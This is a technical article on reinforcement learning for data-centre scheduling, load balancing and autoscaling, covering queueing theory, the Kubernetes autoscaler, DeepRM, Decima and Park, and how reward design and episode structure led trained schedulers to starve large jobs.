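# Reinforcement learning for scheduling and load balancing in data centres and microservices: reward design and failure modes

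## Scheduling, load balancing and scaling as learning problems

A data centre runs many programs on a shared pool of servers, and some of its software decides where each piece of work runs and how much of the servers' capacity it gets. Most of that software follows hand-written rules. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to replace the rules with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to favour those that bring the highest total. Published agents have often beaten the rules by wide margins in simulation, but Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) report in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* that after more than a decade of research, operators still do not use the method in production at scale.

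Four decisions recur. A scheduler picks which waiting job runs next. A load balancer picks the server that takes an incoming request. An autoscaler sets the number of replicas, or running copies, of a service. The fourth decision, which some autoscalers also make, is how to divide CPU time and memory among the programs on each machine. Engineers call adding replicas horizontal scaling, and giving each replica more CPU or memory vertical scaling. Mistakes are more serious in some of these decisions than in others. A load balancer that sends one request to a busy server can send the next one elsewhere, and Khilji and colleagues rate routing as low-risk and easy to reverse. They rate the division of resources as high-risk and only partly reversible, with consequences that can take minutes to appear in measurements.

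### Microservices, targets and slow requests

Developers build many applications from microservices, small programs that each do one thing and call one another over the network. A single click can set off a series of calls, which engineers draw as a call graph with a node for each microservice and an arrow for each call. In an example from *Large Language Models as Realistic Microservice Trace Generators* (2025), a social network has eight microservices, and one user's request reaches four of them. Real systems are far larger. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) analyses 13 days of records from Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, containing more than 20 million call graphs and 17,000 microservices, and a data set from Meta with 18,500 active services. At that size, a delay in one service shows up in all the others that wait for it, so adding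 replicas where the delay is visible may not fix its cause.

A service-level objective (SLO) is an operator's target for something measurable about a service, such as answering 95% of requests within 500 ms. A target for the mean response time can hide slow requests. Google's chapter *Service Level Objectives* describes a system where a typical request takes about 50 ms but 5% of requests take 20 times as long. If every request fell into one of those two groups, the mean would be 97.5 ms, and the service would meet a target of "under 100 ms on average" even though one request in twenty took a second. Operators therefore often set targets on percentiles, such as the 95th percentile, which is the response time that 95% of requests stay within.

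Tail latency is the response time of the slowest requests, often measured at the 95th or 99th percentile. It matters more as a request touches more machines. Dean and Barroso (2013), in *The Tail at Scale*, imagine servers that usually answer in 10 ms but take a second or more once in every hundred requests. A request to one such server has a 1% chance of being slow, but a request that needs replies from 100 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. In a real Google service that also waits for replies from many servers, the 99th-percentile latency was 10 ms for a single server's reply and 140 ms for all the replies. Waiting for the slowest 5% of replies accounted for half of those 140 ms.

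### Queues and Little's law

Much of the delay in a busy system is time spent in a queue. When work arrives faster than the servers can finish it, the queue grows without bound. A server that can finish 10 requests a second but receives 12 falls behind by two every second. After ten minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait two minutes. No controller, learned or not, can prevent this by reordering requests. The operator has to add capacity or refuse some requests (load shedding).

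Queues also form below that limit, because arrivals bunch together. For the simplest textbook queue, with a single server, random arrivals and random service times, the mean number of jobs present is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load as a fraction of capacity. The mean is 2.3 jobs at 70% load and 19 at 95%. A workload shift is a difference between the traffic in training and the traffic met later. A shift that increases traffic by about a third can therefore multiply the mean number of jobs by about eight, and an agent trained at the lower load may not have been trained on any states like the ones it then enters.

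By Little's law, the mean number of jobs in a system, L, equals the arrival rate, λ, times the mean time a job spends there, W. If 0.1 jobs arrive each second and a job stays 60 seconds on average, the system holds 6 jobs on average. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a proof of a few lines. If N jobs arrive during a period T that begins and ends with the system empty, and A is the area under the graph of the number of jobs present against time, then L is A/T. Each job adds one unit of height for as long as it stays, so A is also the sum of all the jobs' times in the system, and W is A/N. Since λ = N/T, it follows that L = λW. The proof does not depend on the order of service. A better order can shorten W, and when it does, L falls in proportion. An agent can therefore learn to reduce mean completion time from the number of jobs present alone, which it can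 count at any moment without waiting for any to finish.

### The rules that learned policies compete with

Researchers usually compare a learned policy with one of a few rule-based controllers. The simplest for ordering jobs is first-in-first-out, which runs them in order of arrival. Suppose a 10-second job reaches a single server just ahead of two 1-second jobs. Under first-in-first-out, they finish after 10, 11 and 12 seconds, a mean job completion time (JCT) of 11 seconds. Shortest job first runs the two small jobs first, so the jobs finish after 1, 2 and 12 seconds and the mean drops to 5. But this rule requires knowing how long jobs will take, and if small jobs keep arriving, a large one can wait indefinitely, which is called starvation. Fair sharing gives each job present an equal share of the server, so both small jobs finish after 3 seconds and the large one after 12, for a mean of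 6. This is slightly slower on average than shortest job first, but it requires no knowledge of job lengths and every job keeps making progress.

The usual routing rule is shortest queue, which sends each request to the server with the fewest jobs waiting. It depends on up-to-date information. Dean and Barroso note that loads can change between the moment a client asks and the moment its request arrives, and that many clients may pick the same idle server at once and overload it. A variant with less overhead compares only two servers and picks the less busy one, which does far better than picking at random.

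The standard rule for the number of replicas is the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA). It comes with Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running and placing containers, the packages in which services run. As Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* explains, the controller wakes every 15 seconds by default and computes

desired replicas = current replicas × (current reading ÷ target reading), rounded up.

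The reading is often CPU use, as a percentage of the CPU that each replica has requested. If 4 replicas run at 90% and the target is 70%, the formula gives 4 × 90/70 = 5.14, which HPA rounds up to 6. If the same load then spreads evenly, each replica runs at 60%. The next check gives 6 × 60/70 = 5.14, so HPA stays at 6 replicas.

Two further settings keep HPA from flapping between sizes. It makes no change when the reading is within 10% of the target, which means between 63% and 77% for a 70% target. Before removing replicas, it applies the highest recommendation it computed in the last five minutes. If the load on those 6 replicas falls to 30%, the formula gives 3, but HPA keeps all 6 until the higher recommendations are more than five minutes old. It adds replicas with no such wait. A threshold rule that lacks these features can perform much worse than the controller operators run, so a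 learned autoscaler's margin over such a baseline means little unless the rule is specified.

All of these rules use only current measurements and make one decision at a time, and operators retune many of them by hand for each deployment. A trained policy could in principle predict a surge in load and add replicas early, or weigh combinations of job and machine that no short rule captures. Khilji and colleagues accept this argument for learning, but they note that the most credible results for reinforcement learning are in load balancing and simple scaling, where the existing rules already do well.

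### A load balancer with two servers

Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, use a simple load-balancing example. Jobs of varying size arrive at random, and the agent sends each one to one of two equally fast servers. The **state** is what the agent observes before it decides, here the two queue lengths, (q1, q2). The **action** is its choice of server 1 or server 2. The **reward** is the number it receives in return, here minus the time since the last action multiplied by the number of jobs in the queues. This negative reward is a penalty that grows when jobs pile up.

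Suppose a 4-second job starts on server 1, and a 2-second job arrives one second later. Counting the job in service, the state is (1, 0). If the agent picks server 2, the new job finishes 2 seconds after it arrives. If it picks server 1, the new job waits 3 seconds for the old one and finishes after 5. The agent receives a penalty of one point for every second each job spends in the system, so the total is 6 points if it picks server 2 and 9 if it picks server 1. Each total is the sum of the two completion times, 4 + 2 or 4 + 5, for the same reason that the area in Little's law gives both the average number of jobs in the system and the average time they spend there. An agent that keeps its total penalty low over a given set of jobs also keeps their mean completion time low.

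The **policy** is the function that maps the state to an action, usually by giving each action a probability. Halfway through training, it might choose server 2 in state (1, 0) with a probability of 0.8. In published systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions with good consequences become more probable. For two equal servers and this state, shortest queue is already known to be the best policy, so the example tests only the training method. The standard method struggled even here, because random arrivals obscure the effect of any one choice. Once the servers differ in speed, no formula gives the best choice, so training could find a policy that isn't already known.

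The **return** is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, and training aims to raise its expected value. Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the **discount** γ is a number between 0 and 1. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps ahead for less than 1%.

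Discounting later rewards suits a data centre poorly. In *Park*, a collection of twelve computer-systems problems for reinforcement learning, Mao, Negi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a large job on a slow server. The job delays any small job queued behind it, whether the small job arrives immediately or much later, but a discounted return gives very little weight to the later delays. They suggest training on the average reward per step instead.

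The load balancer receives a reward at every step. A designer could instead give no reward until the end of an episode, a stretch of training with a fixed start and finish, and then give a single reward, such as minus the mean completion time of all the jobs. In the two-job example, that reward would be −3 for the good choice and −4.5 for the bad one. Over a fixed set of jobs, both schemes rank policies in the same order as long as there is no discount. But per-step penalties give more information about which choice mattered. In the example, the penalty for the first second is the same whatever the agent does next, and the penalties differ only after the second job arrives, when the agent makes its choice. With a single reward after 1,000 jobs, the training method has to work out which of 1,000 choices deserved the credit.

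Giving a reward only at the end of an episode is useful for goals that do not break up into steps. For example, the 95th-percentile response time for an hour is neither the sum nor the average of the percentiles for its sixty minutes. For such goals, a designer who wants a reward at every step must use a proxy that is easier to add up. However, a live load balancer has no last job, so someone has to decide where an episode ends.

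Reward design tends to go wrong when the reward measures a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a designer might penalise the load balancer for the difference between the two queue lengths, on the reasonable assumption that a balanced system is a fast one. With equal servers, the agent learns to pick the shorter queue. If server 1 is three times as fast, the same reward still favours equal queues, even though a job at the back of server 2's queue waits about three times as long as one at the back of server 1's. The agent would therefore score well while leaving users worse off. Designers often combine several goals, such as speed, cost and stability, in a weighted sum, and the choice of weights can then go wrong too.

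### Traces and simulators

Most of this training happens in simulators, mainly because they are faster. In Mao and colleagues' Park environment for Spark, a framework that spreads large data-processing jobs over many machines, one scheduling step takes about 5 seconds on the real system and about 5 milliseconds in simulation. A million decisions, a modest number for this kind of training, would take 58 days on the real system and under an hour and a half in the simulator. Simulators are also safer, because an untrained policy acts more or less at random and its mistakes on a live service would affect users. A simulator can also replay the same arrivals for the agent and the scheduler it is compared with, so that any difference in their results comes from their decisions rather than from chance differences in workload.

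To keep the simulated work realistic, researchers feed the simulator traces, which are logs of the jobs or requests that a real system handled. Park can replay a month of Alibaba's jobs. *HGraphScale* (2025), a study of autoscaling, combines request traces from NASA, Wiki and Alibaba with five applications of 11 to 30 microservices each, for 15 scenarios. *MCRL2* (2026), on a learned scheduler for microservices, uses Alibaba records of CPU and memory use in more than 90,000 containers. Those records span only 12 hours, half of a daily cycle, and include no weekend, holiday or slow growth in traffic.

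A trace also doesn't record what would have happened under different decisions. If the agent sends a job somewhere new, the simulator has to calculate the consequences from a model. Queueing is easy to model, and according to Khilji and colleagues, current benchmarks include it, along with the packing of jobs onto machines and the arrival of work. They say the benchmarks omit contention (programs on one machine slowing each other down as they compete for cache or memory bandwidth), bursts too brief for ordinary monitoring to catch, jitter in scheduling times, and component failures. Dean and Barroso list several of these among the causes of tail latency, and note that reads from solid-state drives can take 100 times as long while the drives clear out old data. A simulator without such effects may get the mean response time about right but greatly underestimate the 99th percentile, which SLOs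 often specify.

Simulators also simplify timing, because the simulated system usually stands still while the agent computes its action. Mao and colleagues warn that a real system may keep changing, so that the decision is based on an outdated state. Monitoring adds observation lag, the delay before the controller sees a change in the system.

One response is to fit the simulator to a particular system. *REACH* (2025), which studies moving microservices between machines while they run, builds its simulator from models of the applications and measurements of their behaviour on a physical testbed. It trains the agent in the simulator, then transfers the policy to the same testbed. This narrows the gap between the simulator and the real system only for the system measured, so an operator with different machines or applications would have to measure again.

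## Decima, a scheduler for Spark jobs, and the starvation of large jobs

DeepRM was an early attempt to schedule a cluster's jobs with a neural network. Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to choose among the first ten waiting jobs and pack them into a simulated pool of CPU and memory. They rewarded it for low slowdown, which is a job's completion time divided by its length. At each timestep the agent receives a penalty of 1/T for every job in the system, where T is that job's length. A job that stays for C timesteps therefore adds C/T to the total penalty, which is its slowdown. If a 1-second job and a 10-second job arrive together at one machine, running the short one first gives slowdowns of 1 for the short job and 1.1 for the long one, while running the long one first gives 11 for the short job and 1 for the long one.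 A second of waiting adds ten times as much to the short job's slowdown as to the long one's, so the trained policy strongly favoured short jobs. At a load of 110% of capacity, there were 23.4% of timesteps in which it held back a job that would have fitted. Nearly all of those jobs were long, and holding them back kept room for short jobs that had not arrived yet.

At 130% load, DeepRM's mean slowdown was 2.81, against 4.59 for the best rule-based controller. Khilji and colleagues reproduced this advantage in simulation in 2026. But DeepRM's mean completion time was 17.6 timesteps, worse than the rule's 16.3. A second agent, which received a penalty of 1 per timestep for every unfinished job, whatever its length, had a mean completion time of 15.1 timesteps but a mean slowdown of 4.16. Loads above 100% make sense here only because each experiment lasted 50 timesteps. In a cluster that runs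 continuously, a policy that puts long jobs last might never run them at such a load.

### Jobs as graphs of stages

DeepRM treats each job as a single block of work. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) introduces Decima, a scheduler for Spark jobs, which consist of stages. Each stage applies one operation, such as filtering a table, to many pieces of data, with a separate task for each piece. Worker processes called executors run the tasks. A stage can start only after the stages that supply its input have finished, so the stages form a directed graph with no cycles. In a log of about 20,000 jobs from Alibaba, 59% have four or more stages and some have hundreds.

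The order of the stages matters because a stage that depends on two others has to wait for the slower one. Mao and colleagues give an example in which a job's final stage depends on two branches, one with 90 task-seconds of work and the other with 10. A rule that always works on the branch with more work left takes about 28 seconds, because after it finishes that branch, the final stage still has to wait for the other. A schedule that finishes both branches at the same time takes about 20 seconds.

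The scheduler also has to decide how many executors each job gets. More executors speed a job up only to a point, and that point differs from job to job. The experiments use TPC-H, a standard set of 22 database queries. With 100 GB of input, query 9 keeps getting faster up to 40 parallel tasks, while query 2 gains little beyond 20. With 2 GB of input, query 9 needs no more than ten. Giving a job executors beyond that point barely speeds it up and leaves fewer for other jobs.

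In a trial with ten random queries and 50 executors, shortest job first gave all 50 executors to the smallest remaining job, which could rarely use them well. Decima ran several jobs at once, gave each about as many executors as it could use efficiently, and finished all ten in 30% less time than shortest job first. Its mean job completion time was 45% lower than first-in-first-out's and 19% lower than fair sharing's.

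### From job graphs to decisions

A neural network usually takes a fixed number of inputs, but the number of jobs and stages in a cluster changes constantly. DeepRM gave its network the details of only ten jobs and a count of the rest. Decima uses a graph neural network, which applies the same small calculation at every stage of every job and so can handle any number of jobs and stages.

For each stage v, the network starts from a short list of numbers, x_v. They are the tasks remaining, the average task duration, the executors now working on the stage, the executors available, and whether those available already belong to the job. It then computes a summary, e_v, of the stage and everything that depends on it:

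e_v = g( Σ f(e_u) ) + x_v.

The sum is over the stages u that take v's output as input, and f and g are small neural networks with learned weights. The calculation starts at the end of the job and works backwards, so the summary of an early stage can include, for example, how much work lies downstream of it.

Decima needs the outer function g to compute the critical path, the longest chain of work that remains after a stage starts, which is useful for scheduling. This requires taking the largest of several values, which a plain sum of f(e_u) cannot do. With f shaped like a logarithm and g like an exponential, the formula approximates a maximum. Mao and colleagues tested this by training versions with and without g to find the stage with the longest critical path in random graphs. The version with g reached near-perfect accuracy after about 150 rounds of training, and the version without it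 never became reliable.

Two more layers of the same kind combine the stage summaries into one summary per job, and the job summaries into one for the whole cluster. The complete model has 12,736 adjustable weights, compared with 89,451 for DeepRM. It makes each decision in less than 15 milliseconds, and decisions on the test cluster were typically seconds apart.

Each action selects a stage to run next and a limit on the number of executors that the stage's job may hold. The network gives every runnable stage a score, q, and picks stage v with probability exp(q_v) / Σ exp(q_u), where the sum covers all runnable stages. If only two stages are runnable and their scores are 2 and 1, it picks the first with probability 73%. It chooses the limit in the same way. Spark then gives the stage free executors until the job reaches its limit. If a job holds ten executors and the agent picks one of its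 stages with a limit of 12, that stage gets two more. The agent keeps acting until there are no free executors or no runnable stages left.

This design is a compromise between assigning every executor in one action and assigning one executor per action. The first would create an enormous number of possible actions. The second would require a very long series of actions, and training would have to work out which ones mattered. Decima cannot interrupt a running task. It can take executors away from a job only when a stage finishes, so a poor decision about a long stage lasts until that stage ends.

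### The reward and Little's law

After its k-th action, the agent receives

r_k = −(t_k − t_(k−1)) J_k,

where t_k is the time of the action and J_k is the number of jobs in the system since the previous one. Every job therefore costs one point for each second it is present, whether it is running or waiting. This is the penalty from the two-server load balancer, applied to a whole cluster.

This reward leads to a low mean JCT because of Little's law, L = λW. The average penalty per second is the mean number of jobs in the system, L. The agent can't change the arrival rate, λ, so it can lower L only by lowering the mean JCT, W.

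If the 1-second job from the DeepRM example runs before the 10-second job, two jobs are present for 1 second and one job for the next 10, so the total penalty is 2 + 10 = 12. This equals the sum of the completion times, 1 and 11 seconds. If the long job runs first, two jobs are present for 10 seconds and one for the last second, so the penalty is 21, which is again the sum of the completion times, 10 and 11 seconds. This reward therefore favours running the short job first, as DeepRM's does, but less strongly. Running the long job first raises total completion time by 75%, while it raises total slowdown, which DeepRM's reward penalises, almost sixfold.

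Mao and colleagues train Decima on the average reward because a discounted sum would give too little weight to later delays. They subtract a running average of rewards over the last 100,000 steps from each new reward, so the agent gains by doing better than its recent average.

Changing the reward changes how Decima schedules jobs. *Network System Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, 2020) compares two versions of Decima on the same batch of jobs. The version trained for mean JCT finished small jobs early, with a mean JCT of 67.3 seconds, and completed the batch in 119.6 seconds. The version trained to finish the last job as soon as possible completed the batch in 102.1 seconds. It kept many jobs open until near the end so that it always had work for idle executors, and its mean JCT was 74.5 seconds.

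### Training with random arrivals

Decima learns by a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. The agent runs through an episode, choosing actions at random according to its current probabilities, and the method then adjusts the network's weights, θ:

θ ← θ + α Σ_k ∇ log π(s_k, a_k) (R_k − b_k).

Here π(s_k, a_k) is the probability that the policy gave to action a_k in state s_k, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. R_k is the return from step k onwards, the baseline b_k is an estimate of the expected return from that step, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The update makes the action more probable in that state if the return was higher than the baseline, and less probable if it was lower.

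Training takes many episodes. At first, the untrained policy can't clear jobs as fast as they arrive, so a huge queue builds up. Hours of simulated practice with such a queue would teach the agent little, because a competent policy would never face one. Mao and colleagues therefore end the early episodes after a short time and restart with an empty cluster. As training goes on, they lengthen the episodes to an average of a few hundred job arrivals. Starting with easy versions of a task and making them harder is called curriculum learning.

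Random arrivals cause a second difficulty. Suppose that half of all episodes have light traffic and an average return of −20 after some decision, and the other half have a burst of large jobs and an average return of −100. The baseline is the overall average, −60. If the agent makes a good choice just before a burst, it might get −95 instead of −100. That is still 35 points below the baseline, so the update makes the good choice less probable. A poor choice before light traffic might get −25, which is 35 points above the baseline. These errors cancel out over enough episodes, but the choice changes the return by only 5 points while traffic shifts it by 40, so the method needs a very large number of episodes to detect the effect of the choice.

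The remedy is a separate baseline for each arrival sequence. Decima's training program draws a random sequence of jobs and runs 16 parallel episodes on it, all ending at the same time. The baseline at each step is the average return of those 16 episodes. In the example, the good choice before a burst now scores +5 and the poor choice before light traffic scores −5. The program then moves on to a new sequence, so the agent still trains on many kinds of traffic. DeepRM had already averaged over repeated runs of the same jobs, though only for short, finite sets.

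In their 2018 paper on variance reduction, Mao and colleagues prove that such a baseline does not bias the policy's updates, even though it uses information about future arrivals that the agent does not have. For a given state and arrival sequence, the baseline b is the same whichever action the agent picks. Its expected effect on the update is b times the sum of π ∇ log π over all actions. Since π ∇ log π equals ∇π, and the probabilities add up to 1, that sum is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. The proof requires that the agent's actions do not affect the arrivals, so it would fail for a service whose users resend their requests when answers are slow.

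The same paper tests baselines that depend on the arrival sequence on the load balancer with two equal servers. They cut the variance of the updates by a factor of 50, so one episode provides about as much information as 50 did before. The reward on new arrival sequences was 33% higher, and only the policy trained with them came close to the shortest-queue rule. The technique requires replaying the same arrivals many times, which is possible in a simulator but not on a live cluster.

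Decima trains in a Spark simulator for at least 50,000 rounds. The paper gives the time per round as about 1.5 seconds in one place and 5 seconds in another, so 50,000 rounds take about one to three days. When several jobs share the cluster, simulated completion times differ from real ones by 9% or less on average.

The simulator's accuracy depends on details such as the delay in moving an executor to another job, which means starting a new process and takes 2 to 3 seconds. If the simulator omits this delay, the agent learns to move executors far more often than makes sense on a real cluster. The reward is the same in both cases, and the mistake comes from the missing delay.

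### How the agent learned to starve large jobs

Mao and colleagues found that when episodes were cut short at a time the agent could predict, it learned to put off certain large jobs until the end of the episode. On a cluster where jobs never stop arriving, there is no such end, so some of those jobs waited forever.

This happens because training does not meet a condition of Little's law. The proof given earlier assumes that the system is empty when the period ends, so that every job's full time in the system counts. A training episode that stops at a fixed time leaves some jobs unfinished. Each has added a penalty of one point per second so far, but the time it still needs adds none. The agent can therefore reduce its total penalty by leaving the most time-consuming jobs until after the episode ends.

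A small example shows how strong the incentive to starve large jobs is. A 1-second job arrives at a single machine every 2 seconds, starting at time 0. A 10-second job is also waiting at time 0, and the machine cannot interrupt a job once it has started.

- If the scheduler never runs the long job, each short job starts at once and stays for 1 second. On average half a short job is present, along with the long one, so the penalty over T seconds is 1.5T.
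- If the scheduler runs the long job first, that job costs 10 points. The short jobs queue up behind it. The first waits 10 seconds, the second 9, the third 8, and so on until the queue clears at 20 seconds. These waits add up to 55 points, and the short jobs' own running time costs 0.5T as before. For any T of at least 20, the total is 65 + 0.5T.

The two totals are equal when T is 65. In any shorter episode, never running the long job gives a lower penalty than running it first. Over an hour, starvation gives a penalty of 5,400 points against 1,865, because leaving the long job in the queue adds a point every second, while running it first adds at most 65 points in total. If the scheduler let the first short job finish and started the long one in the gap that follows, the extra penalty would fall to 56 points, but starvation would still give the lower penalty in episodes shorter than 56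 seconds.

An agent trained only on short episodes would learn to starve the long job even without tracking elapsed time. In longer episodes with a predictable end, it has the same incentive whenever a large job arrives near the end.

Mao and colleagues' remedy was to end each episode at a random time drawn from an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, so the expected time remaining is the same however long the episode has lasted. Starting a large job therefore never becomes less worthwhile as the episode goes on, and an agent that puts the job off faces the same choice again a moment later.

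Ending episodes at random times does not prevent starvation if the episodes are short. If the episodes in the example last 30 seconds on average, starving the long job adds an expected 30 points to the penalty, and running it first adds about 48. If they last ten minutes on average, starving it adds 600 points and running it first adds fewer than 65. Decima's training starts with short episodes, so it initially still favours putting large jobs off, and the agent has to unlearn this as the episodes grow.

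Large jobs also starved when the agent was trained on batches, with all the jobs present from the start and each episode lasting until the last job was done. Every job's penalty is counted in such an episode, so ending episodes at random times would not help. Putting the largest jobs last is a good policy for a batch, because the small jobs run out and the large ones then get their turn. When jobs arrive continuously, there is usually another small job to put first. The agent kept following this policy, and the large jobs waited indefinitely as the load rose. The remedy is to train on a continuous stream of jobs.

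Mao and colleagues report observing the effect of predictable episode ends but give no figures for it. They did measure the effect of batch training. Above 65% load, the agent trained on batches did worse than the best rule-based controller, although the same kind of training works well when jobs arrive in batches.

In both cases, the agent learned the wrong behaviour because the training episodes differed from the conditions it would work in, not because the reward formula was wrong. Averaged over a long enough period, the penalty in the example is higher with starvation (1.5 points per second) than without it (0.5). Even a well-trained Decima guarantees nothing to any particular job. It minimises the mean completion time, which can fall when many small jobs finish slightly sooner and one large job finishes much later. Mao and colleagues suggest a heavy penalty for each missed deadline,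 or a reward based on the 90th percentile of completion times, for operators who care about such cases. A strict guarantee of fairness would require a different kind of training, in which the agent optimises within fixed limits.

### Results on a 25-node cluster

Mao and colleagues tested Decima on a real Spark cluster of 25 virtual machines with two executors each. The first test used batches of 20 TPC-H jobs, in combinations that had not occurred in training. Job sizes were very uneven, and 23% of the jobs contained 82% of the work. Over 100 such batches, Decima's mean job completion time was 21% lower than that of the best scheduler it was compared with.

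The comparator, a tuned form of fair sharing, was strong. It gives each job a share of the executors proportional to its total work raised to a power, α. Every job gets an equal share when α is 0, while at −1 a job with a tenth of another's work gets ten times as many executors. The researchers tried 41 values between −2 and 2 for every batch and kept the best, which was usually close to −1. An operator could not do this in practice, because it requires running each batch many times. The tuned rule beat equal shares by 11%, and equal shares beat shortest job first, which wastes executors on jobs too small to use them.

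Only the original experiments support the 21% figure. Khilji and colleagues found that the released code cannot recreate the cluster comparison, and in simulation their retrained Decima beat a static division of the executors by just 3.0%.

In the second test, 1,000 jobs arrived at random, 45 seconds apart on average, for a load of about 85%. The tuned rule was the only rule-based controller that kept up. A scheduler can fall behind at this load if it gives jobs too many executors, because each task then runs more slowly and the job spends more time moving data, which increases the total work. Decima's mean JCT was 29% lower than the tuned rule's. Much of the difference came from the busiest period, when Decima completed jobs about twice as fast. It gave small jobs more executors than the tuned rule did, but mostly no more than they could use efficiently.

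A third set of tests replayed the Alibaba log in the simulator, with up to 30,000 executors in four memory sizes. Decima was trained on the first half of the log and tested on the second. Its mean JCT was 32% lower than that of the best comparator, a version of the existing scheduler Graphene that the researchers had adapted to fixed executor sizes. For the smallest fifth of jobs, Decima used 39% more of the largest executors than the adapted Graphene did. This wastes memory, but the reward depends only on the number of jobs present, and small jobs release the memory quickly. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptation may have helped Decima, because a scheduler that could divide memory freely might have split the large executors into smaller ones.

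The researchers removed parts of the design one at a time and retrained the agent at several loads in the simulator to find out which parts mattered. At high load, every version with a part missing did worse than the tuned rule.

- **No limit on executors.** The agent gave all free executors to one stage at a time and could not keep up with arrivals even at 55% load. This was the most damaging change.
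- **No graph network.** The agent saw only the raw numbers for each stage. It could not tell small jobs from large ones or judge how busy the cluster was, and the queue grew out of control as the load rose.
- **No arrival-specific baselines.** Above 75% load, mean JCT was about twice as high as with them.

A standard reinforcement learning method with a standard network would have performed worse than the tuned rule, which is a formula with one adjustable number. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not explain Decima's margin over that rule.

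Nobody can compute the best schedule for a realistic cluster, so it is harder to say how much room for improvement remains. Mao and colleagues built a simplified version with ten jobs, no start-up delays and no loss of efficiency from extra executors. They tried all 3.6 million orders in which the jobs could run. Decima did 9% better on average than the best fixed order, because it can change its priorities while the jobs are running.

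### When jobs arrive faster than in training

All of these results come from workloads similar to the ones in training. To measure the effect of a workload shift, Mao and colleagues trained several agents with different average times between jobs, then tested them all with an average of 45 seconds. Each mean appears with the spread they reported.

| Scheduler | Mean JCT at 45-second spacing |
|---|---|
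| Decima, trained at 45-second spacing | 65.4 ± 28.7 s |
| Decima, trained on a mix of spacings and given the current one | 76.6 ± 33.4 s |
| Decima, trained on a mix of spacings | 82.3 ± 31.2 s |
| Tuned fair sharing | 91.2 ± 23.5 s |
| Decima, trained at 75-second spacing | 104.8 ± 37.6 s |

The agent trained at 75-second spacing took 60% longer per job than the one trained for the right workload, and 15% longer than the tuned rule. If 45-second spacing produces a load of 85%, then 75-second spacing produces about 51%. Many services' loads vary this much between night and day. In the textbook single-server queue, the mean number of jobs rises from about 1 to almost 6 as the load rises from 51% to 85%. An agent trained on the quieter cluster therefore gets little experience of choosing among many waiting jobs, which is when good scheduling matters most.

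Training on a mix of spacings between 42 and 75 seconds removed most of the damage. The resulting agent beat the tuned rule by 10%, though it was 26% slower than the specialist. When the agent also received the current spacing as an input, its advantage over the rule grew to 16%. It could then behave differently in quiet and busy periods, whereas the agent without that input needed one policy that worked tolerably in both. The spreads are wide compared with the 9-second gap between the mixed agent and the rule, so the 10% advantage is less certain than the harm from training at the wrong spacing.

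Other changes hurt performance less. In simulations based on the Alibaba log, training with a fifteenth of the jobs raised mean JCT by about 8% compared with training at full scale, and training with a tenth of the executors raised it by 3%. Decima also beat the best rule when it had no estimates of task duration, since the shape of a job's graph and its number of tasks still give some indication of its size.

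These tests cover only changes that the researchers could specify in advance. Mixed training worked because the test spacing was within the range used in training, and an operator would have to know that range before training. Mao and colleagues expect larger changes in real clusters, and propose either training against deliberately difficult workloads or letting the agent keep learning while in use. Continued learning is slow, however. Decima needed tens of thousands of rounds of simulated practice to learn one workload, and a real workload may change again long before an agent gathers that much experience.

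## Load balancers trained in simulation and from logs

A load balancer can learn without handling live traffic, either in a simulator or from logs of past decisions. Researchers had tried both by 2019. An agent trained in a simulator learned a policy that worked well only for the mix of jobs it was trained on. Among policies evaluated from logs, the one that scored best was the slowest when it ran.

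### Park's load balancer

The load-balancing environment in Park, which Mao and colleagues released in 2019, simulates ten servers with speeds from 0.15 to 1.05 units of work per unit of time. Jobs arrive at random, 55 time units apart on average. Their sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a mean of 300 units of work. Most jobs are small, but the largest 1% contain about 22% of the work. On average, 5.45 units of work arrive per time unit and the servers can do 6, so the load is about 90%.

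The state is the size of the incoming job and the amount of work in each queue, and the action is the choice of a queue. The reward for decision i is

r_i = −Σ_n [min(t_i, c_n) − t_(i−1)],

where t_i is the time of the decision, c_n is the time at which job n finishes, and the sum covers all jobs present since the previous decision. (Mao and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign but describe the reward as a penalty.) The agent acts only when a job arrives, and the minimum stops the count for any job that finishes between two arrivals. Otherwise this is Decima's penalty of one point per job per unit of time.

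The agent is compared with a greedy rule that picks the queue with the least work relative to the server's speed. The rule ignores how long the new job will take. If the slowest server is empty and the fastest has 300 units of work waiting, the rule sends a 300-unit job to the slowest server, where it takes 2,000 time units. The fastest server would have finished it in 571, including the wait. The agent observes the job's size and can avoid this mistake, so part of any advantage over the greedy rule comes from using the job's size, which the rule ignores.

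### The reserved server

In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained an agent on jobs of two typical sizes, small and large. It learned to keep one server free of large jobs. When the mix of sizes changed, the agent still kept large jobs off that server, which wasted capacity and reduced the amount of work the system could finish.

A small example shows why the same policy can help and then do harm. Two equal servers each run their jobs in order of arrival. Every 25 seconds, two 10-second jobs arrive together, followed by ten 1-second jobs at one-second intervals. A shortest-queue policy puts one large job on each server, so nearly every small job waits for a large one to finish. A policy that reserves server 1 for small jobs puts both large jobs on server 2. The second large job takes 20 seconds instead of 10, but every small job finishes 1 second after it arrives.

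If three 10-second jobs arrive every 25 seconds, with no small jobs, the total work is still 30 seconds per cycle, and the two servers together have 50 seconds available. But the reserving policy sends every job to server 2 and leaves server 1 idle. Server 2 falls 5 seconds further behind in each cycle, so after an hour it has a 12-minute backlog.

| Jobs arriving every 25 seconds | Mean JCT, shortest queue | Mean JCT, server 1 reserved |
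|---|---|---|
| Two of 10 s and ten of 1 s | 7.9 s | 3.3 s |
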